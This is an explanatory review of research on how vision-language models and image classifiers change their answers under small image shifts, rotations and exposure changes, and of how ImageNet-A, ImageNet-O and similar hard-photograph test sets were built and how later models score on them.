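- eight versions with up to 16 pixels added to or cropped from every side
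- one version at 90% of the original size, and two more that fill the space around the smaller picture with black or white
- two rotations, by 30 degrees either way
- six versions with red text across the picture, such as "Answer 'Yes'".

The text differs from the other changes because a model may take it as an instruction. At least one of the six texts changed GPT-4o's answer for 92% of images. The figures below leave out the text because including it would greatly exaggerate the effect of harmless changes.

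To measure stability, Rosenfeld and colleagues collected a model's answers to all versions of a picture and calculated their entropy,

H = −Σₐ pₐ log pₐ,

where pₐ is the share of the answers that were a. If every answer is the same, that share is 1 and H is 0. A picture counts as stable only if H is exactly 0, so a single different answer is enough to make it unstable. For each kind of change, they also reported the share of altered versions that got a different answer from the original.

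They tested GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash on 560 images from NaturalBench. *Same Answer, Different Representations* used the same eight shifts on other models, with multiple-choice questions from a collection called SEED-Bench. The results for shifts alone were as follows:

| Model | Questions from | Individual shifts that changed the answer | Images with at least one changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
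| GPT-4o | NaturalBench | 8% | 19% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | NaturalBench | 7% | 17% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | NaturalBench | 8% | 24% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | NaturalBench | 6% | 17% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | NaturalBench | 4% | 11% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | SEED-Bench | 6.2% | 16.8% |
| Gemma-3-4B | SEED-Bench | 9.7% | 22.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | SEED-Bench | 14.5% | 35.5% |

The results don't seem to come from cyclic shifts cutting objects in two at the edge of the picture, though such cuts can happen and might matter for counting questions. Adding or cropping a few pixels on every side, which moves nothing to the opposite edge, changed the answers of GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash for about as many images (18% and 17%) as cyclic shifts did.

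The models are hard to rank from this table because they resize pictures differently. LLaVA-1.5 shrinks every picture to 336 by 336 pixels, so a four-pixel shift in a picture 1,024 pixels wide becomes only about 1.3 pixels. The rates also can't be compared with those for ImageNet classifiers, which choose among 1,000 labels, because a model that can answer only "yes" or "no" has far fewer ways to change its answer.

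As with classifiers, accuracy barely reflects these changes. In one run, Qwen3-VL-2B answered questions about 27,944 shifted pictures. The shift turned a right answer into a wrong one 694 times and a wrong answer into a right one 618 times, so accuracy fell by only about 0.3 percentage points.

### Did the shift change the answer, or did chance?

Language models can give different answers to the same question because they normally choose each word partly at random. Rosenfeld and colleagues turned off this random sampling. But a model on a company's servers can sometimes still vary in its answers, and they don't report sending the unaltered picture several times to check for this.

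Their results for GPT-4o make this gap serious. Shifts, added or cropped borders, both kinds of rescaling and 30-degree rotations each changed its answer 8% of the time. A 30-degree rotation alters a picture far more than a four-pixel shift does, so one would expect it to change more answers. The rates would be equal if about 8% of GPT-4o's answers varied randomly from one request to the next, whether or not the picture changed.

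The open models provide better evidence, because researchers can run them on their own computers and turn sampling off. When they did, the models' answers still changed after 4% to 8% of shifts on NaturalBench. *Same Answer, Different Representations* calculates the probability of each option and takes the highest instead of sampling, and Qwen3-VL-2B's answers still changed after 6.2% of shifts. Random sampling therefore can't explain the open models' results. Shifts probably change many of the closed models' answers too, but the exact rates are uncertain.

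Many of the changes occur where the model was already unsure. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the correlation between confidence and stability under visual changes was 0.76, although this calculation appears to include the overlaid text. Rewording each question in ten ways, without altering the picture, changed the answer at least once for about a third of the questions. Stability also varied with the type of question. On SEED-Bench, at least one shift changed Qwen2.5-VL-7B's answer for 31% of images with counting questions, but only 14% of images with questions about the whole scene.

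### Are larger models steadier?

*Same Answer, Different Representations* concludes that larger vision-language models are no more robust than smaller ones. Most of the supporting comparisons include overlaid text, which a larger model may follow more often because it reads better. But Gemma-3 shows the same pattern with shifts alone. The 12B version answered 53% of the unaltered questions correctly, compared with 47% for the 4B version, yet shifts changed the 12B version's answers about one and a half times as often.

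This doesn't hold for every family, since Qwen2.5-VL-7B was steadier than Qwen2.5-VL-3B. A weak model can also look steady because it tends to choose the same option whatever the picture shows, so studies of stability need to report accuracy as well.

### Slightly brighter or darker pictures

Shifts and rotations move the edges of objects relative to the pixels and the patch grid, but a change in exposure does not. If changing the exposure also changes a model's answers, aliasing is unlikely to be the main reason.

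Jung, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Looks the Same, Answers Differently*, took pictures from physics questions that require several steps of reasoning and made them about half a stop brighter or darker, a modest adjustment on a camera. They tried 15 random exposures of each picture and apparently counted a flip if any of them changed the model's answer. The answer flipped for 9.6% of pictures with GPT-5.5, 21.7% with Claude Opus 4.8, 47.6% with Qwen3-VL-8B and 62.4% with Gemma-3-12B.

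Over fifteen attempts, random variation alone could change some answers. If GPT-5.5 gave a different answer to just 0.7% of identical requests, independently each time, about 9.6% of pictures would get at least one different answer even if exposure had no effect. For Claude Opus 4.8, a rate of 1.6% would be enough. Jung and colleagues report no repeated requests with unaltered pictures for these two models, so the effect of exposure on them remains unclear. The flips of the two open models are stronger evidence because they ran without random sampling, and when one complete test was repeated, all 1,040 outputs were identical.

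Some evidence suggests that GPT-5.5's flips weren't purely random. Qwen3-VL-8B also flipped on 31 of the 41 pictures where GPT-5.5 did, compared with about 20 if the two models' flips were unrelated. Exposure may affect both models in similar ways. But both may instead be unsure about the same difficult questions, in which case chance alone would change GPT-5.5's answer more often on those pictures.

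Some of these changes seem to arise as the models write out their reasoning. In one example, Qwen3-VL-8B wrote identical text about two exposures of a picture of a robot until it wrote "a new task" for one and "another task" for the other. It then reached different conclusions about what the robot would do. Jung and colleagues examined the points where such pairs of texts first differed or, once realigned, differed again. At 93% of these points, the probabilities of the two most likely next words or word fragments were within 0.3 of each other, compared with 12% elsewhere. A slight change in the picture can therefore change a close choice between words, and the rest of the reasoning follows from that choice.

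A small test in *Same Answer, Different Representations* found much less sensitivity to light. Adjustments to brightness and contrast changed at most 1.8% of Qwen3-VL-2B's answers to questions on 100 everyday pictures, while blurring changed 8.0%. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because this test used simpler questions and its figures are rates per altered picture, not per 15 attempts.

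GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are the newest closed models in these stability tests. The shift tests used older closed models, including a version of GPT-4o from May 2024. Neither set of results shows how later models behave.

### Recognising a rotated object and reasoning about rotation

A vision-language model can fail to recognise the object in a rotated picture, much as a classifier mislabels a tilted photograph. It can also recognise the object but give a wrong answer to a question about the rotation, which is a different kind of mistake.

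Rosenfeld and colleagues come closest to testing recognition. They enlarged the frame so that rotating the picture cut nothing off. At least one of the two 30-degree rotations changed GPT-4o's answer for 15% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash's for 16%. Some of these changes may be reasonable, since the answer to "Is the squirrel climbing up?" depends on which way up the picture is. They therefore ran another experiment that separated such questions from those that rotation should not affect, such as whether a man is wearing a grey suit. They rotated the pictures through a full circle in 30-degree steps. Answers to the orientation questions changed more often, but a considerable number of the other answers changed too.

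In *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026) tested models' reasoning by showing them two images and asking whether rotating the first could produce the second. GPT-5.2 answered correctly for 99.5% of pairs of photographs, but only 75.6% of pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts, many of them rare. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92.7% and 76.9%. Guessing would give 50%. The photographs were rotated by quarter turns and the characters by 10 to 90 degrees, so the angles may explain part of the difference.

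A wrong answer in this test doesn't show that the model failed to recognise the object. Qiu and colleagues found that models did better when asked whether two images contained the same object than whether one was a rotated version of the other. Qwen3-VL-8B answered "no" to almost every question about rotation, including 99.5% of those about photographs that were rotated copies.

Yet the same Qwen3-VL-8B detected rotation with 99.6% accuracy in *Rotated, but How Far?* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2026). The test used photographs of products on a turntable, so the objects turned about a vertical axis and revealed different sides. Models could usually tell that an object had turned, but not how far. GPT-5.4 detected rotation with 97.9% accuracy, but was right only 40.3% of the time when judging whether the angle was below, equal to or above 90 degrees. Guessing would give 33.3%, and people scored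 93.3%.

Three open models that Wang, Cai and colleagues examined closely gave 0, 90 or 180 degrees as the exact angle in at least 91.8% of cases, and still did so when the pictures were missing. A simple classifier trained on the models' internal numbers was better than the models' own answers at distinguishing small, medium and large rotations. The models had therefore extracted some information about the angle from the pictures but didn't use it in their answers.

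*Readable Yet Unpredictable* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested separately whether models can read a rotated picture and whether they can imagine the rotation. It used strings of characters that remain readable upside down, as a 6 becomes a 9. Qwen3-VL-8B read 93.3% of the original strings correctly and 94.7% of the rotated ones. But when it saw only the original and had to predict how it would read upside down, it was right 2.1% of the time, and the best of the nine models tested scored 6.1%. The high reading scores don't show that these models can read upside-down text, since the rotated strings consist of ordinary upright characters. Vision isn't the main cause of the low prediction scores, because models also did badly when they received the strings as typed text.

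## Which unedited photographs fool classifiers, and how were they found?

Classifiers also fail on photographs that nobody has shifted, rotated or retouched. The best-known collection of these is ImageNet-A, which contains 7,500 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes how they built it by adversarial filtration, discarding every picture that ResNet-50 labelled correctly. Networks that correctly label about 90% of ordinary ImageNet pictures of these classes get only about 2% of ImageNet-A right. A companion set, ImageNet-O, tests a different failure, using pictures of things outside the classes a network knows.

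### Building ImageNet-A

Some of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are very hard to tell apart, such as Norwich and Norfolk terriers. Hendrycks and colleagues picked 200 classes so that mistakes among them would be glaring, such as taking a Persian cat for a candle. They left out rare classes such as snow leopards, abstract ones such as "spiral", common backgrounds such as valleys, and classes that tend to overlap, such as bees and honeycombs.

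Most of the photographs came from Flickr and from iNaturalist, where people post and identify pictures of wildlife. Hendrycks and colleagues preferred these sites' user labels to search engine results, because search engines rank pictures with convolutional networks and might never return pictures that those networks misclassify. However, *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) lists the search engine DuckDuckGo among the sources, so this precaution was incomplete.

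The selection then had four steps:

1. Two versions of ResNet-50, both choosing among only the 200 classes, classified ten crops of each photograph. If any crop got the right label, the researchers discarded the photograph.
2. They also discarded it if either network gave the correct class a score above 15%.
3. They kept at most 15 examples of any one confusion, because some, such as Persian cat and lynx, were far more common than others.
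4. They went through the remaining photographs by hand and kept clear, high-quality ones that showed only one of the classes.

The first step matters because a small movement of the crop can change a network's prediction. ImageNet-A excludes any photograph that ResNet-50 misclassifies in one crop but classifies correctly in the next, so an unlucky crop can't explain ResNet-50's errors on this set. Sensitivity to small changes and errors on naturally hard photographs can still occur together. In successive frames of a swimming alligator, the predicted label changed between unrelated classes, and the classifier labelled other pictures of the alligator as a cliff, a lynx and a fox squirrel.

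The fourth step guards against wrong labels. If a picture's label is wrong, a classifier that answers correctly is marked wrong, so any filter that keeps failures also collects labelling errors. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this on ImageNet's 50,000 validation pictures, using a later relabelling by hand. Overall, 11.1% of the original labels were wrong, compared with 61% among the pictures that 66 classifiers all got wrong. Guo also applied ImageNet-A's filtering rule, without the hand selection, to the validation pictures in ImageNet-A's 200 classes, and 24.1% of the pictures it kept had wrong labels.

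Based on one annotator's blind check, about 10% of ImageNet-A's labels are wrong, with an uncertainty range of 5% to 16%. The hand selection therefore seems to have worked, and the labels are about as accurate as those in ordinary ImageNet. A perfect classifier would still score about 90% with a tenth of the labels wrong, so labelling errors can't explain a score of 2%.

### From 81,413 dragonflies to 80

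For the dragonfly class, Hendrycks and colleagues downloaded 81,413 photographs from iNaturalist. A basic filter left 8,925, from which they shortlisted 1,452 and then chose 80.

They don't define the basic filter. If it consisted of the tests with ResNet-50, about 11% of the photographs fooled both networks in all ten crops. But that figure is a poor guide to the error rate someone photographing dragonflies should expect. Some of the 8,925 photographs may not show a recognisable dragonfly. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (2023), who built a test set from iNaturalist pictures for *In or Out?*, found that the pictures often show only an animal's traces or remains. On the other hand, the ten-crop rule removes many photographs that a network would get wrong in ordinary use, when it sees only one crop.

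The mistakes on the shortlist were varied. It has 1,452 photographs and at most 15 examples of each confusion, so it must include at least 97 different wrong labels, about half of the 199 available. Because of the 15-example limit, the shortlist doesn't show which mistakes were most common.

The last figure, 80, is about one in a thousand of the downloads, but it is almost no guide to how rare such photographs are, because Hendrycks and colleagues could have chosen hundreds more. The numbers are enough to conclude that anyone with a classifier and a large enough pool of pictures can find many failures of this kind, but not to estimate the rate for other classes or for photographs that people take for other reasons.

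### Do other networks fail on the same photographs?

The filter guarantees that the ResNet-50s used in it fail. (The published score for ResNet-50 is 2.17% and not zero, presumably because the researchers tested a separately trained copy.) It guarantees nothing about other networks. If the photographs had exploited only accidents in one network's weights, DenseNet-121, which has a different design, should have got most of them right. These are some of the results from the 2021 version of the paper:

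| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| AlexNet | 1.77% |
| VGG19 | 2.11% |
| DenseNet-121 | 2.16% |
| ResNet-50 | 2.17% |
| ResNet-152 | 6.05% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×8d) | 10.2% |
| Res2Net-50 | 14.59% |
| Res2Net-152 | 22.4% |
| DeiT-base | 28.2% |

Random guessing among 200 classes would give 0.5% accuracy. The failures transfer from the filter to other networks, as crafted attacks often do. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that an attacker can therefore easily defeat a classifier by showing it photographs that other classifiers get wrong, without accessing its weights or calculating pixel changes.

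Transfer between networks is less surprising for unedited photographs than for crafted attacks. A photograph that is hard for one network is likely to be harder than average for any other, especially if both were trained on the same ImageNet pictures. Transfer therefore shows that the failures aren't quirks of one network, but it doesn't establish that all networks share a flaw.

It also weakens quickly as networks improve. DeiT-base, a vision transformer, was right about thirteen times as often as ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. Taori and colleagues tested 204 models and found that those less accurate than ResNet-50 on ordinary pictures scored close to chance on ImageNet-A. Above ResNet-50's level, each additional percentage point on ordinary pictures came with at least eight more on ImageNet-A. On test sets not filtered with a model, the initial drop was smaller, but later networks recovered more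 slowly.

The position of the bend suggests that the very low scores depend partly on which network did the filtering. Taori and colleagues mention a similar case with language models. When researchers published Swag, a filtered test of common-sense reasoning, the best model scored 59% and a human expert 85%. Two months later, a new model, BERT, scored 86%. *Natural Adversarial Examples* nevertheless attributes the errors on ImageNet-A to deep flaws in classifiers, such as relying too much on colour, texture and background.

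### Training methods that hardly helped

Hendrycks and colleagues first tried to fix the failures with training methods that had made networks more robust in other tests. A ResNeXt-50, a relative of ResNet-50, trained on the 200 classes scored 1.31% on ImageNet-A. Adding copies of the training pictures repainted with the textures of artworks, which discourages a network from relying on texture, raised this to 2.09%. Training against crafted pixel attacks also helped only slightly, and training against the strongest attack lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures from 89.22% to 81.88%.

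Changing the network's design helped more. Squeeze-and-Excitation is a component that strengthens or weakens whole feature maps according to what the rest of the picture contains. Adding it to ResNeXt-101 raised accuracy by less than one point on ordinary pictures but by about ten on ImageNet-A. Hendrycks and colleagues concluded that ordinary tests can hide a technique's benefit. However, Taori and colleagues' results suggest that a gain of almost one point on ordinary pictures normally comes with a gain of about eight points on ImageNet-A, so the component may have no special benefit for these photographs.

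### How confident are the wrong answers?

The filter for ImageNet-A selected photographs for low confidence in the correct class (at most 15%), not for high confidence in a wrong one. The remaining confidence could go almost entirely to one wrong class, or be spread over so many that the top label scored only 20%. *Natural Adversarial Objects* (Lau, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes photographs like those in ImageNet-A as causing "egregious, high-confidence errors", which is true of some. For example, ResNet-50 labelled one candle a jack-o'-lantern with 99.94% confidence, although the picture contains no pumpkin or carved face.

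To measure confidence across the whole set, Hendrycks and colleagues used calibration. A classifier is well calibrated if, for example, the answers it gives with 60% confidence are right 60% of the time. Their measure of miscalibration is

√E[(P(correct | C = c) − c)²],

where C is the network's confidence in its answer and E is the average over all answers. If a network gave every answer with 60% confidence but was right only 2% of the time, the error would be 58 percentage points. On ImageNet-A, where nearly all answers are wrong, the measure therefore mostly reflects how confident the wrong answers are.

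A second measure leaves out the pictures on which the network is least confident. It averages the accuracy on the remaining pictures over every possible share left out, so it is high if the network is more confident when it is right. Larger networks and networks with Squeeze-and-Excitation did better on both measures.

However, filtering distorts these results. Suppose a network is perfectly calibrated on the downloaded photographs, so that 40% of its answers with 60% confidence are wrong. If the researchers keep only the photographs it got wrong, its accuracy at 60% confidence falls to zero, and it looks badly overconfident. Networks that weren't used for filtering make many of the same mistakes, so their results are also distorted, but less.

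### Confidence about unfamiliar things

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-O from 2,000 pictures that a ResNet-50 had assigned with high confidence to one of 200 known classes. The pictures come from the full ImageNet collection, which has more than 21,000 classes, and their labels lie outside the usual 1,000. None of the labels available to the classifier is supposed to be correct, so a good classifier should be unsure.

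The test mixes these pictures with 10,000 ordinary ones from the 200 known classes and ranks them all by the classifier's confidence, lowest first. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which can be calculated by taking, at each unfamiliar picture, the share of pictures up to and including it that are unfamiliar, and averaging these shares. A perfect ranking puts all the unfamiliar pictures first and scores 100%. A random ranking scores about 16.67% (2,000/12,000), and the worst possible ranking scores about 9%.

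ImageNet-O tests whether a classifier's confidence can separate unfamiliar pictures from familiar ones. ResNet-50 scored 16.20%, DenseNet-121 16.11% and ResNet-152 18.00%, which means their confidence was almost useless for this. DeiT-base did best, with 24.8%. ImageNet-O leaves out the unfamiliar pictures that made ResNet-50 unsure, so these scores don't show that networks can never notice unfamiliar things.

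Some of the confident answers may also have been right. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random pictures from ImageNet-O and found that, excluding unclear cases, 20.2% showed something from the 1,000 known classes. An analytical balance, for example, is a kind of scale, and a pickle is a cucumber. Such pictures lower the scores of better networks more, since those networks are more likely to recognise the object.

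Newer systems do much better on ImageNet-O. In *Fi-ImageNet-1k*, Rozumnyi, Suchánek and colleagues (2026) paired the EVA02-L classifier with each of 21 methods for detecting unfamiliar pictures. They set each method to accept 95% of ordinary pictures, and the best one wrongly accepted 18.0% of ImageNet-O. This is close to the share of ImageNet-O that Bitterwolf and colleagues found to contain known objects, so many of the pictures counted as errors may have been accepted correctly. Nobody has checked whether they are the same pictures.

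Rozumnyi and colleagues also found harder photographs without selecting them by a model's mistakes. They examined ImageNet validation pictures that a later relabelling had not assigned to any of the 1,000 classes, and identified 655 that showed something else, such as a Denison barb, a fish, labelled "electric ray". EVA02-L wrongly accepted at least 65.0% of these, whichever detection method they used. But the people who originally checked ImageNet's labels had also accepted these pictures, so the set is a poor example of photographs that people recognise and machines don't.

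### Other searches and an earlier meaning

The term "natural adversarial" had a different meaning in earlier work on faces. Rozsa, Günther and colleagues (2016), in *Are Facial Attributes Adversarially Robust?*, trained 40 networks to recognise attributes such as age or a smile. They called a photograph a natural adversarial image if a network misclassified it but an imperceptible change to its pixels would correct the answer. One example was a man labelled a woman. Nearly 73% of the misclassified training pictures they tested met this definition. The definition covers only photographs that are close to being classified correctly, whereas those in ImageNet-A may be far from it.

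Lau and colleagues applied filtration to object detectors, which draw a box around each object and label it. They ran EfficientDet-D7 on about 1.9 million pictures and found 43,860 candidates (about 2.3%) with errors made at confidence above 0.8. Annotators then removed wrong labels and unclear objects, which left 7,934 pictures, or about 0.4% of the total. That figure is a better guide to how often clear, confident errors occur than the dragonfly example, although it comes from one detector and one collection.

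On these pictures, EfficientDet-D7's mean average precision, a score out of 100 for finding and labelling objects, fell from 53.4 on a standard test to 13.6. Six other detectors scored between 10.0 and 15.2. Many of the pictures show things outside the detector's 80 categories, such as a shark that EfficientDet-D7 labelled an airplane. When Lau and colleagues stopped counting such detections as errors, EfficientDet-D7's score rose to 26.6.

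They concluded that newer detectors are no more robust. But using EfficientDet-D7 to filter the pictures may have put it at a disadvantage. The smaller EfficientDet-D4, which is less accurate on the standard test, scored 15.0 on the filtered pictures, higher than EfficientDet-D7. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) raises the same concern about such tests in general.

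Researchers can also search for a particular weakness. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) presents pictures that ImageNet classifiers assign to an object's class even though the pictures show only something that often accompanies the object, such as graffiti without a freight car. *DASH* (2025) describes a search for real photographs in which vision-language models report an object that isn't there. One version of the search generates images to deceive the model, then retrieves similar photographs from a huge collection of web pictures. This resembles a crafted attack, although the photographs it finds are unedited.

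*6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) instead uses medical images chosen for their rare anatomy, such as extra fingers or fused kidneys, and matches them with images of typical anatomy. The 25 vision-language models tested averaged 71% accuracy on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones, while three medical students averaged 91.2% and 83.0%. When a hand had more than five fingers, the models answered "five" in 74% of cases.

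## Why are those photographs hard, and how have later models done?

Researchers explain the errors on ImageNet-A in two ways. A network may respond to the wrong part of the photograph, because the object is small or surrounded by other things. Or it may respond to the object but misclassify it, because the object's texture, colour or outline resembles another class. Only the second explanation bears directly on the claim that networks recognise objects differently from humans. If a photograph shows a lynx on a bench and the network outputs "bench", the mistake reveals little about how the network recognises a lynx.

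### Background and clutter

*Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared the stingrays and red foxes in ImageNet-A with those in ordinary ImageNet pictures. In ImageNet-A the animals often filled less of the frame and had more clutter around them, and some of the stingrays lay on a shore. The researchers then used Grad-CAM on 100 random photographs to highlight the areas that contributed most to a network's answer. In about 70% of the photographs that the network got wrong, the highlighted area did not overlap the object. In one of these, the network labelled a lynx on a wooden bridge "park bench" with 73% confidence.

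Such maps are only suggestive, so Li and colleagues also tested classifiers that had help finding the object. They built object detectors from several classifiers. For EfficientNet-B7, a large convolutional network, a separate detector proposed 20 regions of each photograph, EfficientNet-B7 labelled each region, and its most confident label became the answer. In another test, ten volunteers cut out the objects by hand. One version of EfficientNet-B7 was trained with AdvProp, which adds images altered to fool the network to the training data.

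| Network | Whole picture | With a detector | Object cut out by hand |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.00% | 10.23% | 25.17% |
| ResNeXt-101 (32×4d) | 5.85% | 22.31% | 34.80% |
| The same with Squeeze-and-Excitation | 14.17% | 22.17% | 38.03% |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 38.09% | 45.74% | 49.29% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | 44.70% | 53.95% | 59.63% |

Every network did better with a detector, and better still with the hand-made crops. Squeeze-and-Excitation helped ResNeXt-101 on whole pictures but not when a detector was used. Li and colleagues suggest that Squeeze-and-Excitation and the detector both reduce the influence of the background, so using both adds little.

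Cutting out an object and resizing it to fill the input both removes the background and enlarges the object. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues gave ResNet-50 the cut-out objects at roughly their size in the whole picture. Accuracy was 16.94%, compared with 25.17% for the enlarged objects, so about two thirds of the gain came from removing the background. But the filter had guaranteed that ResNet-50 would start near zero, and any new view of a photograph could change its answer, so its score was almost certain to rise.

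EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp is a better guide because nobody used it to filter the photographs. Its error rate fell from about 55% to 40% when people isolated the objects, so locating the objects for it removed only about a quarter of its errors.

Li and colleagues made a new set, ImageNet-A-Plus, to study the errors that remain. They left out photographs with very small objects and those whose object ResNet-50 could recognise once it was cut out. They then cropped the rest until the object filled about as much of the frame as is usual for its class in ImageNet. EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp was 49.57% accurate on the resulting 3,286 pictures, up from 35.48% on the same photographs before cropping. The remaining errors are harder to blame on the background. On this set, ResNet-50 mistook a red fox for a flamingo and a monarch butterfly under gauze for an apron.

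### Zooming in

Enlarging each photograph and keeping only the middle is an even simpler aid. Taesiri, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *ImageNet-Hard*, found that this alone raised ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.09% to 14.58%, and that of ViT-B/32, a vision transformer, from 9.64% to 24.69%. This works because the objects tend to be small but near the centre, so ImageNet-A keeps photographer's bias towards centred objects but not towards large ones. Networks may therefore improve on it partly by learning to concentrate on the middle of the picture.

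Taesiri and colleagues also tested how much an ideal choice of zoom could help. They made up to 324 versions of each photograph, at 36 sizes and nine positions, and counted a success if a network labelled any version correctly. With the 36 most useful versions, ResNet-50 succeeded on 55.68% of ImageNet-A, but 36 random guesses among the 200 classes would succeed up to 18% of the time. The full 324 versions outnumber the classes, so guessing could succeed every time and those results mean little for ImageNet-A.

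Choosing the ideal zoom also requires knowing the right answer. Taesiri and colleagues therefore tried a method that adjusts the network to each test picture so that it gives the same confident answer for 16 random close-ups. ResNet-50's accuracy rose from 0.00% to only 1.31%, and a version with stronger data augmentation improved from 7.97% to 13.61%. At least with this method, a network that has to find the frame itself evidently misses most of the benefit of good framing.

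Zooming to the centre did not help CLIP, an OpenAI model trained on captioned pictures from the internet. It was already 71.28% accurate on ImageNet-A, and Taesiri and colleagues suggest that it needs some background to recognise an object. A tight crop may therefore be more of a problem for CLIP than a cluttered scene.

### Texture, colour and shape

Hendrycks and colleagues looked through tens of thousands of candidate photographs and described several kinds of mistake that seem to concern the object itself. Networks apply visual concepts too broadly, mistaking thin radiating lines for a harvestman (a long-legged relative of spiders), or digital clocks for keyboards and calculators. They also seem to rely heavily on colour and texture. In one demonstration, a network labelled a picture "banana" with high confidence, but classified it correctly after the researchers changed the colours.

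Other mistakes involve things that often appear together. Networks associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and leafy branches with capuchin monkeys. These errors don't fit neatly into either kind of explanation, because the network is responding to the surroundings but may have learned them as part of the class "shovel". Hendrycks and colleagues attribute the errors to training with one label for a whole picture and nothing to mark which part the label refers to. They compiled their list by inspection, so it shows that these mistakes occur but not how common each one is.

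To measure the role of texture, Hoak, Sheatsley and McDaniel (2024), in *Err on the Side of Texture*, recorded which object labels ResNet-50 gave to about 363,000 artificial pictures of 56 textures, such as "grid" and "waffled". They then matched each real photograph to the texture whose usual responses were closest to the network's scores for that photograph. By this method, over 90% of ImageNet-A's photographs contain a texture other than the one most common for their true class. They conclude that texture bias explains why such photographs fool networks.

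That conclusion is too strong, because the method identifies the texture from the network's own answer. If ResNet-50 labels a photograph "honeycomb" for some unrelated reason, its scores will resemble those it gives whichever texture it usually labels "honeycomb", and the method will report that texture whether or not the photograph contains it. Almost any set of wrong answers would therefore appear to come from misleading textures. As a check, ten students each matched textures to 200 photographs and agreed with the method 61% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. But those photographs came from ImageNet's ordinary validation set, on which the network is usually right.

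The artificial textures provide evidence that isn't circular. ResNet-50 assigned an object label with over 96% confidence to more than 25,000 of them (about 7%), although they showed no object. Some of these labels are sensible, such as "waffle iron" for a waffled texture, and a person who had to choose from the 1,000 labels might well choose the same one.

In Hendrycks and colleagues' tests, training ResNet-50 on pictures repainted with the textures of artworks, which discourages it from using texture, raised its accuracy on ImageNet-A by only 0.13 percentage points. If texture were the main cause of the errors, the gain should have been much larger. The same training greatly improves accuracy on artificially corrupted pictures, so it does change the network. I think the ImageNet-A result is stronger evidence against the texture account than Hoak and colleagues' 90% is for it, though the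 training may reduce a network's reliance on texture without removing it.

### Near misses and wrong labels

Overlapping classes, such as "tusker" and "African elephant", can make a test count a reasonable answer as an error, but they explain few of the errors on ImageNet-A. *Automated Classification of Model Errors on ImageNet* (Peychev, Müller and colleagues, 2024) used a program to sort the errors of 962 models by cause. Overlapping classes accounted for less than 0.8% of the errors on ImageNet-A, compared with up to 8.5% on ordinary ImageNet. ImageNet-A's classes were chosen to avoid such overlaps, which evidently worked.

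Confusions between similar classes were more common. For plants and animals, they made up as much as 47% of a model's errors, and their share rose with the model's accuracy. An untrained person might also make these mistakes, unlike labelling a Persian cat as a candle, so the errors of better models are weaker evidence that classifiers are unlike humans.

The program attributed at most about 6% of the errors on man-made objects to confusion between things that often appear together. This doesn't refute the explanations based on background, because the program could detect only pairs of ImageNet classes, such as a ski mask labelled "ski", and would miss a leafy branch labelled "capuchin". Even for the best models, the program left at least half of the errors on ImageNet-A unexplained.

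### From 2% to over 90%

Later models classify most of these photographs correctly. The scores below come from several papers and three kinds of test. In the ordinary test, the whole network is trained on ImageNet. A linear probe keeps an already trained model fixed and trains only a simple classifier on its output. In a zero-shot test, a model trained on pictures and captions chooses the class whose written description best fits the photograph.

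| Model | Test | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | ordinary | 2.17% |
| ResNet-50, first trained on ten times as many pictures | ordinary | 11.41% |
| EfficientNet-B7 with AdvProp | ordinary | 44.70% |
| CLIP (ViT-L/14) | zero-shot | 71.28% |
| DINOv2 | linear probe | 81.7% |
| DINOv3 | linear probe | 86.9% |
| Perception Encoder | linear probe | 89.0% |
| Perception Encoder | zero-shot | 92.6% |

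The linear-probe figures come from *DINOv3* (2025). The last figure comes from *Perception Encoder*, by Bolya, Huang and colleagues (2025), who trained their model on 5.4 billion captioned pictures and then 22 million videos. The Perception Encoder appears twice in the table with different scores, so small differences between models mean little if the tests differ.

Models have little left to gain on ImageNet-A. Given Guo's estimate of how many of its labels are wrong, a perfect classifier would score between 84% and 95%, and the Perception Encoder already scores within that range.

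### What produced the rise?

More training data accounts for some of the improvement. The two ResNet-50 rows give the cleanest comparison because they use the same network and differ only in earlier training. A large model evidently also needs varied pictures to learn from. *DINOv2* (2023) reports that MAE, a large vision transformer trained without labels on ImageNet alone, scored only 10.2% with a linear probe, while OpenCLIP scored 63.8% in the same test.

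But data is not enough without a large model either. Bolya and colleagues trained three sizes of the Perception Encoder on the same collection of pictures. The smallest scored 62.4%, the middle one 89.0% and the largest 92.6%. The larger versions also received pictures at higher resolution, which should help with small objects. This probably explains only a little of the difference, since another large model, EVA-18B, improved only from 87.3% to 88.9% when the width of its pictures increased from 224 to 336 pixels.

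DINOv3 learned from pictures alone, so its score of 86.9% on ImageNet-A shows that a model can do well on these photographs without training on captions. Franca, which also learned this way, scored 56.5%, although it was only 3.6 percentage points less accurate than DINOv3 on ordinary ImageNet. Each point of difference between the two models on ImageNet corresponded to more than eight points on ImageNet-A, close to the steep relationship that Taori and colleagues found among much older networks.

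Some of the rise in scores could come from models having seen test photographs in training, with captions naming the objects, rather than from better recognition. ImageNet-A's photographs came from public websites, and Li and colleagues warned in 2021 that huge collections of internet pictures might come from the same sites. The papers reporting these scores give no estimate of how much this matters.

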